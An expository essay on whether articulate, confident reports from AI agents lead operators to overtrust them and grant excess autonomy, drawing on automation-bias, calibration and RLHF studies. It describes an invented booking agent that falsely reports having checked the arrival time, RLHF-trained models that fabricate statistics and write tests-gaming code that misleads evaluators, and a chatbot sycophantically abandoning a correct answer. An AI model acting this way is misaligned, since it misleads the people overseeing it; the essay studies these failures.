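# Fluent language as a misleading signal of competence in autonomous agents

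## The argument that fluent agents are trusted too much

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, filling in forms or paying a bill. Most agents today are built around a large language model, a system that has learned to write from an enormous body of text. Agents set out plans, describe their progress and report the outcome in articulate, assured prose, whether or not the work is right. Some researchers worry that this prose leads the people in charge to supervise agents too lightly. The worry is understandable, but it is rather hard to state precisely because it combines claims about readers, about machines and about what people do with permission settings.

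An invented case helps to distinguish these. Nadia, an engineer in Boston, has a meeting in Lisbon at noon on Thursday. She asks a booking agent for the cheapest direct flight that gets her there in time. The agent replies that it will search the direct flights, discard any that arrive too late, compare the remaining fares and buy the cheapest. Two minutes later, it reports that it has compared the available flights, checked the arrival time against her meeting and secured the best fare, and that everything is in order for her trip. Nadia reads this and goes back to work. The agent has bought a ticket for a flight that leaves Boston on Thursday evening and lands in Lisbon on Friday, after her meeting.

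Such agents exist in practice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes assistants of this kind, in which a language model first drafts a step-by-step plan and then turns it into a sequence of actions by calling outside tools, such as a flight-booking service.

### Trust, reliance and granted autonomy

Nadia is the agent's *operator*, the person who sets its task and decides what it may do without her checking. She made two such decisions here. She accepted the report without opening the ticket, and some weeks earlier she chose "always allow" when the agent asked for permission to use her card. These decisions are separate from her opinion of the agent.

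*Trust* is an operator's belief or attitude that the agent will do the task well. In *Trust in automation*, a review that predates language-model agents by many years, Lee and See (2004) add that trust matters when a person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the agent's output or letting it act. Lee and See use a model from social psychology to explain how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape the person's attitude towards it. That attitude combines with workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the machine and the person's confidence in her own skill to form an intention. She acts on the intention only if circumstances allow.

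Trust and reliance can diverge at many points along that path. Nadia may doubt the agent but accept its report because a client is on the phone. Or she may think highly of it and still open every ticket because her firm will not reimburse a wrong one. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which studies students choosing between AI systems and human experts, calls this "trust-reliance dissociation". A student may rely on the source she trusts less because it is easier to reach.

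*Granted autonomy* is the set of actions an operator lets an agent take without prior approval. It is a standing form of reliance: accepting a report covers one ticket, whereas "always allow" covers every future purchase, including those Nadia has not yet thought of. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. (They use "operator" only for a user who does the planning herself, at the lowest of their five levels; here it means anyone who sets an agent its task.) *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. A high capability rating informs the permitted level but does not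 determine it. Someone therefore has to choose the permissions, and the argument about fluent agents is about what influences that choice.

### Overreliance, and why a trust questionnaire misses it

In a 1997 article on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on a machine *misuse*, without implying malice, and the neglect of a useful one *disuse*. With agents, *overreliance* means accepting wrong output or failing to check what should have been checked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it in much the same way and stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling. Nadia overrelied when she accepted the wrong ticket. Her choice of "Always allow" is harder to judge, because whether she should have kept reviewing purchases depends on how often the agent errs, how much an error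 harms her and how much effort a check takes.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a calibrated forecaster makes with 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. An agent is calibrated when its *expressed confidence* (how sure it sounds, or says it is) matches how often it succeeds. Lee and See apply the term to the operator's trust as well, calling it calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Trust should be compared with the agent's *reliability*, the probability that it does a task of a given kind correctly. An agent may be excellent at finding fares and poor at working out dates, so a single level of trust in it will be wrong for one or the other. Nobody observes reliability directly, but an operator can observe *demonstrated performance*, which is the agent's record of successes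 and failures. At the start there is hardly any record to observe.

A good deal of research asks people how much they trust an agent, but their answers can't show whether they overrely on it. Suppose three operators each receive ten bookings from an agent, two of which are wrong. Nadia rates her trust in the agent at six out of seven and accepts all ten. Omar also rates his at six, but he checks every booking and sends back the two wrong ones. Ruth rates hers at three and accepts all ten because she has no time to check. Ruth overrelies on the agent as much as Nadia does, even though she trusts it less than Omar, who caught both errors.

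Counting acceptances is not a much better measure. If Ruth turned suspicious and rejected five bookings at random, she would on average reject one wrong ticket and four right ones. Her overreliance would halve, but she would be no better at telling good tickets from bad ones. Omar can tell them apart, an ability called *discrimination*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how experiments measure trust and reliance and argue that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. To judge that, a researcher must know in each case whether the machine's advice was correct and what the person did with it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, adds two criteria: whether a person's trust changes with the evidence about performance, and whether her action suits the risk of the task.

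### The argument in five premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows, with the fifth premise as its conclusion.

1. People read fluent, assured language as a sign of competence.
2. In agents, that sign is a poor guide to whether the agent did this task right.
3. So operators' trust exceeds the agent's reliability.
4. Trust determines how much autonomy operators grant.
5. So operators grant more autonomy than the agent's reliability warrants.

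Ibrahim and colleagues come close to the first half of this argument when they warn of users "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability". Even before language models, Lee and See held that trust often rests on surface features of an interface that have no obvious link to what the system can do.

The claim about how people read combines two properties of a text, its fluency and the confidence it expresses. *Fluency* is how articulate, well organised and easy to read the text is, whether or not it is true. A report can be well written and full of doubt, or blunt and certain ("Booked. All fine."). An experiment that changes both properties at once cannot show which one influenced readers.

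The claim about agents is statistical. A sign is useful only if it appears more often when the work is right than when it is wrong, and Nadia's report fails this test if the agent would have written the same sentences whichever ticket it had booked. The claim is also limited to individual tasks. Good prose might distinguish a strong model from a weak one and still not help a reader judge whether a particular booking is right.

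The argument's weakest logical step is the conclusion that trust is excessive. A signal that carries no information can distort trust without making it too high. Suppose the agent gets nine bookings in ten right, and Nadia, who has had bad luck with software, would have guessed six in ten. Its polished report raises her estimate to eight, which is closer to the truth even though the polish is irrelevant to the agent's accuracy. The conclusion follows only if operators start near or above the true figure and don't correct their estimates using better information, such as the ticket itself or the record of earlier bookings. Such operators may well be common, but that claim requires evidence.

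The link from trust to autonomy is too strong as worded. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. The argument needs only the weaker claim that, other things being equal, an operator who trusts an agent more lets it do more. But greater autonomy can also lead to greater trust. Lee and See describe a loop in which people mostly have to rely on a machine before they can see how it behaves, so using it builds trust. People may also watch a trusted machine less closely, so their trust can keep growing while they miss occasional faults. Evidence that trusting operators grant more autonomy would not show which came first.

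### Rival explanations

If a survey of permission settings found that operators let their agents do nearly everything without asking for approval, the result would fit the argument that fluent agents are trusted too much, but it would fit several explanations in which fluency plays no role equally well.

People may also approve an agent's requests out of habit. Nadia may have clicked "allow" forty times before, and now clicks it as she would dismiss a cookie notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission prompts, cautions that a long run of approvals may come from tiredness and routine rather than increased trust. Automation bias, the general tendency to defer to a machine's output, is a related cause, and it doesn't require language, since a warning light can also trigger it.

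Some people let an agent act unchecked because approving every step is a nuisance, and they would rather accept the risk. They need not think the agent reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), on how agents handle users' files, describes people who switch on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three ways in which an operator comes to overuse a machine. She may not notice that she has an alternative, she may misjudge what each option is worth, or she may judge correctly and take the worse option anyway. Misplaced trust is an example of the second, and the other two can occur without it.

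Of the rival explanations for trust, a good track record is the most reasonable. If the agent has booked thirty flights correctly, giving it more autonomy is sensible, even if an occasional error goes uncaught. Lee and See mention the view that light monitoring can be optimal because it balances the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. This view complicates the definition of overreliance, which counts every wrong ticket accepted, even when the operator's checking routine could not be improved. Whether an operator grants too much autonomy has to be judged from the routine as a whole rather than from one bad ticket.

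In practice, it is hard to tell whether reviewers trust an agent because of its good record or out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), on human review of code that agents write, gives three possible explanations for a rising approval rate: reviewers are updating rationally on good results, a backlog is pushing them to approve, or repetition has dulled their scrutiny. It separates the first from the third by asking whether reviewers still inspect as carefully as before. This test is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer with good grounds for confidence would also inspect less, and the paper itself accepts that some reduction in effort may be rational.

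The cleanest way to separate the effect of the prose from the effects of habit, convenience and track record is to change only the prose. One group of operators would receive Nadia's polished report, and another would receive a curt note with the same facts. The agents would err equally often and have the same history with their operators. If the prose had no effect, both groups would grant the same permissions.

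Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that operators grant agents too much autonomy, because they may be granting too little. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, argued in February 2026 that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the gap being real, but that does not make the claim false. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called this kind of underuse "disuse". If operators do hold back, polished reports could raise trust and therefore autonomy, as the argument claims, but the result would be fewer needless checks. To show that operators grant too much autonomy, a study has to measure how reliable the agent is at the task and compare that with what the operator lets it do.

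## When fluent language is evidence of competence

It can be reasonable to judge a speaker's competence by the way she talks. A surgeon who explains an operation clearly and fluently probably knows more about it than one who struggles to find words. Whether Nadia can reasonably judge her booking agent the same way depends on how much more often the agent sounds assured when it is right than when it is wrong.

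### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one writes it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(assured | right) ÷ P(assured | wrong)

Here P(assured | right) is the probability that the speaker sounds assured, given that the work is right. If the ratio is 1, the belief does not change.

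Suppose an agent and a human expert each get 70% of their tasks right, so the odds that a report is right are 70 to 30, or 2.33, before anyone reads it. The expert sounds assured in 80% of the cases she gets right and 30% of those she gets wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 2.67, so an assured report from her raises the odds to 6.2, a probability of about 86%. The agent sounds assured in 98% of the cases it gets right and 95% of those it gets wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1.03, so an assured report raises the probability from 70% to only about 71%. An operator who applies the expert's ratio to the agent's assured reports therefore overestimates the probability that they are right by about 15 percentage points.

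| Out of 1,000 tasks, 700 done correctly | Human expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assured and right | 560 | 686 |
| Assured and wrong | 90 | 285 |
| Hedged and right | 140 | 14 |
| Hedged and wrong | 210 | 15 |
| Chance of being right if assured | 86% | 71% |
| Chance of being right if hedged | 40% | 48% |

In this invented example, the agent's hedges are useful, since about half of its hedged reports are wrong, but they are very rare. The expert's hedging would alert an operator to 210 of 300 errors, and the agent's to only 15.

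Agents also write at length, but several statements in the same tone from the same source are not independent evidence, even when the source is human. Nadia's report confidently stated that the agent had compared the flights, checked the arrival time and secured the best fare. If she treated these three claims as independent and applied the expert's ratio three times, she would overcount the evidence and end up 98% sure.

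### Why people use the cue

Some of the effect arises before a reader thinks about the speaker. *Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information, and information that is easy to take in tends to seem true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder ones true at chance level and the easier ones true more often than that. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for repeating a statement. People can also learn to reverse it: Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught participants to associate easy processing with falsehood, and participants learned this more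 readily for colour contrast than for repetition.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, came closer to testing the quality of prose by changing the words instead of their colour. Of 110 Stanford students he polled, 86.4% admitted to having complicated their language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In his first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application for graduate study and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, and others read a version in which he had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the original averaged 0.67, the partly altered version −0.17 and the fully altered one −2.1.

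Clumsy substitutions might explain that result, so Oppenheimer also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Thirty-nine students rated the author's intelligence out of seven. Those who knew it was Descartes gave 6.5 after the simpler translation and 5.6 after the harder one; those who didn't gave 4.7 and 4.0. In a third experiment, he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and the author's rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80.

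All three results point the same way, but none is strong. Oppenheimer reports the first two as significant at the 5% level, but the standard test on his figures gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, and the third result is almost exactly at the threshold. If the pattern holds, readers give an agent more credit for a report that is easy to read than for one that sounds learned. In his last experiment, however, readers who could see an obvious, irrelevant reason why a text was hard to read overcorrected for the difficulty.

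Confidence is a separate cue, from which the reader infers something about the speaker. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the third they credited that adviser with more correct calls. An earlier account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that there were 24 stocks and that two thirds of students would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both advisers had called the same number of stocks correctly. The underlying assumption,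 which Price and Stone named the *confidence heuristic*, is that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

A third of the students did not choose that way, and later work suggests who they might be. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation made certainty plausible. Thoughtful people are not necessarily immune, because Price and Stone had found that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned, if anything, *towards* the overconfident adviser. Palmeira and Heath also found that an adviser who makes several forecasts looks more expert when his confidence varies. An operator who has read fifty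 reports from the same agent, all in the same tone, can notice that lack of variation.

### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

People drop the heuristic fairly readily once they have seen an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with courtroom testimony in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible, unless the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, in which case they found the sure witness less credible. In the other, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They favoured the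 confident witness until they learned that both had made a mistake about something earlier in the day, and then they favoured the unconfident one. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence of how a speaker's confidence relates to her accuracy.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that Price and Stone's students stayed loyal to an adviser who was no better than his rival because it was hard for them to work out how well the advisers had done. They asked 377 people, most of them students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser sounded either very sure or quite unsure, and was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Some participants learned after each estimate how the adviser had done, and they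 gave the lowest credibility rating to the adviser who was sure and wrong, 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for the one who was unsure and wrong.

Participants who learned nothing about the advisers' accuracy rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones (3.54 versus 3.20), whether or not the advice was good. They moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's.

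A third group could find out how the adviser had done by paying one lottery ticket per photograph. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% paid at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. This should worry anyone who supervises an agent, because although confident speakers lose credibility when they are caught being wrong, their confidence makes people less likely to check. Nadia could have learned that her agent was wrong by opening the ticket, which would have taken perhaps a minute, but the report's confident tone made that seem unnecessary.

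### Why the cue weakens in language models

The word "language" covers two abilities that usually develop together in people. Cognitive scientists, including Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, call one *formal linguistic competence*, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as grammar and which words go together. The other is *functional linguistic competence*, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of the situation. Nadia's agent wrote a faultless sentence about her arrival time but did not work out that an evening flight from Boston reaches Lisbon the next day.

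A model learns the formal patterns of language from text and applies them to every subject, including those it handles badly. Models' functional competence has grown enormously in the past few years, so they are right far more often, which raises the 70% in the example. Greater accuracy alone does not change the likelihood ratio, which improves only if the prose gets less assured when the work is wrong.

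Training methods have also affected tone. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people mark which of a model's outputs they prefer, and a second system, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families before and after this training. The models expressed doubt more often than certainty before the training, and certainty more often than doubt after it. A publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, explicit expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86.

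Human raters marked down hedging in the data used to train that reward model, but the data do not show that they liked certainty. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts that raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Expressions of doubt were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% against 4.47%), and in direct comparisons raters preferred doubtful texts less often than either plain or emphatic ones. Raters were content with flat statements, like those Nadia's agent writes.

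Those models date from 2023, but reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty. It also describes a correction that reduced the bias in every model tested, so developers can repair this fault. Approval can push prose towards vagueness as well as bluntness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports experiments in which training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The training also increased the frequency of empty rhetoric, unverified claims, literally true but misleading statements, and weasel words, which are vague without admitting doubt.

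How certain a model sounds can also depend on the conventions of the language it is using. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o marked its degree of certainty, 59% of the markers were hedges in Japanese, whereas 80% expressed certainty in Mandarin. An operator who switches her agent from Japanese to Mandarin would therefore find that it sounds more certain for reasons unrelated to its work.

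Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, mostly with an instruction to indicate certainty. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. About a fifth of all answers expressed certainty, as did 17% of the wrong ones. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4, which is well below the imaginary expert's 2.67 but still above 1, so the models' tone carried some information about whether they were right.

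*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that approval training can make wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers had people judge the output of small models, with about seven billion parameters, before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and could see the model's answer and argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

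After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the models' answers to the reading questions and 14.3 points more of their programs, though the models barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one reading experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Laziness does not explain the increase, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

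On the reading questions, training mostly changed how the model argued. The untrained model would start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, or invent evidence that made no sense. The trained model defended one answer consistently. In one case it fabricated economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Only this half of the experiment is about prose. In the other half, training made the model's programs harder to read, and they fooled evaluators by passing the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

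As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for being approved. It got better at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore comes from rewarding an imperfect proxy for correctness. It can arise even when raters aren't rushed, since the reward model in one of the reading experiments had learned from people who judged without a time limit. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an answer before the evaluator rates it, to make the reward a better guide. On tasks outside its training domain, a model trained this way outperformed conventionally trained ones on every measure, although the conventional model had made a slightly better first impression in a study with human shoppers.

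### Maynard's "honest non-signals"

None of this explains why readers would keep applying the ratio they use for people. Maynard (2026) offers a hypothesis in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. He calls a model's fluency an "honest non-signal" because the model really is fluent, but its fluency lacks the meaning it would have in a person. A person usually needs years of study to talk fluently about a difficult subject, while a model can do it with almost no effort. Maynard extends the point to helpfulness, warmth and the lack of any visible motive.

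His account rests on work by Dan Sperber and colleagues on *epistemic vigilance*, which is people's monitoring of a message for reasons to doubt it as they take it in. If they find none, they provisionally accept what they hear. People know that advertisers' words take little effort to produce, but Maynard thinks they are on guard partly because the advertiser obviously wants something. An agent earns no commission, and a reply that addresses Nadia's own meeting looks as though someone took trouble over it.

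Maynard says this is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly. If it is correct, readers would give AI-written text credit regardless of its accuracy, and more credit than they give to equally fluent human text. Adding hedges and hesitations would reduce that credit. He expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned about the system, know that the stakes are high, have expertise of their own, compare several sources, or repeatedly see the system fail.

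A non-signal, taken literally, has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, but the figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models of 2023 gave a weak signal. A more serious difficulty is that people partly learn vigilance, as Maynard himself says. The public became sceptical of advertising, though it took decades. Operators who work with agents every day may already be adjusting. If so, experiments on people who had hardly used a chatbot will overstate the problem.

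The hypothesis is most persuasive when applied to retractions, which Maynard's commentator Punya Mishra illustrates in *Honest Non-Signals* (2026). Mishra showed the chatbot Claude a doctored version of a well-known optical illusion, in which one circle really was larger than the other. Claude answered correctly, but when he asked whether it was sure, it apologised and changed to the wrong answer. If a person retracted an answer this way, it would mean that she had looked again and found a mistake. This is a single anecdote, but it should discourage operators from using "Are you sure?" to check an agent's work.

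### Good models and right answers

The models that write best have generally also reasoned best. An operator who is impressed by good prose may therefore be responding to real evidence of competence.

The objection is correct within limits, as an example shows. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time and a weak one 60%. The strong agent writes a polished report in 95% of cases and the weak one in 50%, and for both agents the polish is unrelated to whether the particular task went well. Someone who receives a report that is equally likely to have come from either agent should start with a 75% estimate that it is right. If the report is polished, the estimate should rise to about 80%, because the strong agent is more likely to have written it. But if she knows which agent wrote it, her estimate should be 90% for the strong agent or 60% for the weak one, regardless of polish.

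Operators nearly always know which agent they are using, so the objection doesn't help Nadia decide whether to accept today's ticket. It is stronger for the choice of "always allow", because a standing permission should depend on the agent's average reliability, which the quality of its prose might indicate to a newcomer with no record to go on. Even there, polished prose is becoming less informative. If the weak agent also wrote polished reports 95% of the time, a polished report would leave the newcomer's estimate at 75%, where it began.

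Evidence on actual models is indirect. Zhou and colleagues found that two of the smaller models in their set, LLaMA-2-7B and Claude Instant, expressed doubt more often than certainty, while six of the nine expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. This is consistent with more capable models sounding more certain. If so, the ratio of 1.4 may overstate how informative the cue is, because it pools nine models of unequal quality and part of it could come from better models sounding more certain in general. For any one model, the ratio might be closer to 1.

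The experiments by Wen and colleagues count against relying on polish even to choose between models. Readers unknowingly compared two versions of the same model, one of which argued much more coherently but was right hardly more often. Developers who train for approval can apparently produce this difference unintentionally. To settle the matter, researchers would need a set of agents whose reliability on a given kind of task is already known. They could then compare how well polish predicts success across the whole set with how well it does so among each agent's own attempts.

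## Automation bias, with and without language

People accepted wrong output from machines long before machines could write. Psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits, where the output was a warning light or a short alert on a panel. Their experiments give an idea of how much people over-rely on machines when the output contains no fluent prose.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, favouring its output even when other information contradicts it. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who named it, divided it into two errors. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it. Nadia made a commission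 error when she accepted the report on her Lisbon ticket. She would have made an omission error if the airline had moved her flight, the agent had not mentioned it, and she had overlooked the airline's email.

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. A complacent pilot doesn't look at the gauge, whereas a pilot with automation bias may look at it and follow the machine anyway. In practice the two overlap, because a person who has stopped looking will miss problems the machine fails to flag.

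### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people with and without an automated aid handled the same events. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol aligned with a moving target, using a joystick. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 such events.

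Half the students had only these instruments. The other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and six other times it recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. They also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. All of them recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate. Only one student followed none of the wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter followed all six.

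Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. The published abstract's claim that people without the aid did better is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the whole session. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events matter most, since missing an engine fire would be worse than missing many map markers.

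The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. In the argument about fluent agents, excessive trust leads to excessive autonomy, but these students overrelied on the aid without trusting it too much, at least if their estimates are a fair measure of trust.

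Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or who felt that it relieved them of responsibility, followed more of its wrong recommendations (correlations of 0.59 and 0.66). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka's summary describes this last relation the other way round, but the students were estimating how often the aid failed, so the negative correlation supports the reading given here.

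### Steady machines and busy people

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed how monitoring declines. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

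After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently whether the routine was constant or variable. Complacency therefore seems to require both a predictable machine and other work that competes for attention. Most people who use agents have other work, which is usually why they delegated the task.

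The result also suggests how prose might matter. An agent's reliability can vary a great deal between kinds of task while its reports all sound the same. An operator might then think the agent's reliability is constant and relax, as the participants with the constant routine did. The experiment did not test this, because its routine did not report in prose.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that both result from how people allocate attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

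Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire to airline pilots. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of an engine fire, but almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

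Experience does reduce the problem in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product, but no argument for it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but still rated most of the images with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

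The conclusion about training needs qualification. In a second experiment, Skitka's group had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify every recommendation, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The last group followed 2.59 of six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 for the group with the usual instructions. Training therefore reduced commission errors by about a third, but it left omission errors unchanged. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation affected either type of error, which suggests that a standing reminder to check an agent's work may not be enough.

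### When people abandon a machine

Other research finds that people rely on machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well students had done in a business degree, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, their own, both or neither for 15 applicants. Participants then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

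The model was better. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error on this task, and 90–97% more on another, which was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, in all four studies that varied what people saw. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better, and even they tended to avoid it. (In one of the smaller studies, the effect among these people was too weak to be statistically significant.)

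Before seeing any results, participants in the first study had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70 on a five-point scale). Confidence in the model was 2.49 among those who saw only its results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

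The students who followed a faulty cockpit aid and the forecasters who rejected a superior statistical model were in very different positions. The forecasters learned the right answer after every forecast, had no competing work, and had to choose deliberately between the model and a person. The students were busy in the simulator, the aid was already running, and they could discover its mistakes only by looking at the instruments. A reasonable guess is that aversion appears where errors are easy to see, and automation bias where finding them takes effort. It remains a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

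The kind of task and the operator's control also matter. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier work in which people preferred friends to algorithms for recommending books, films and jokes, but agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought a computer had produced it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

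Nadia could rely on the agent too much before she discovers an error and too little afterward. She accepts its report because checking is a chore and the mistake is not visible. When she discovers on Thursday that her flight leaves after her meeting, she may stop using the agent altogether, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

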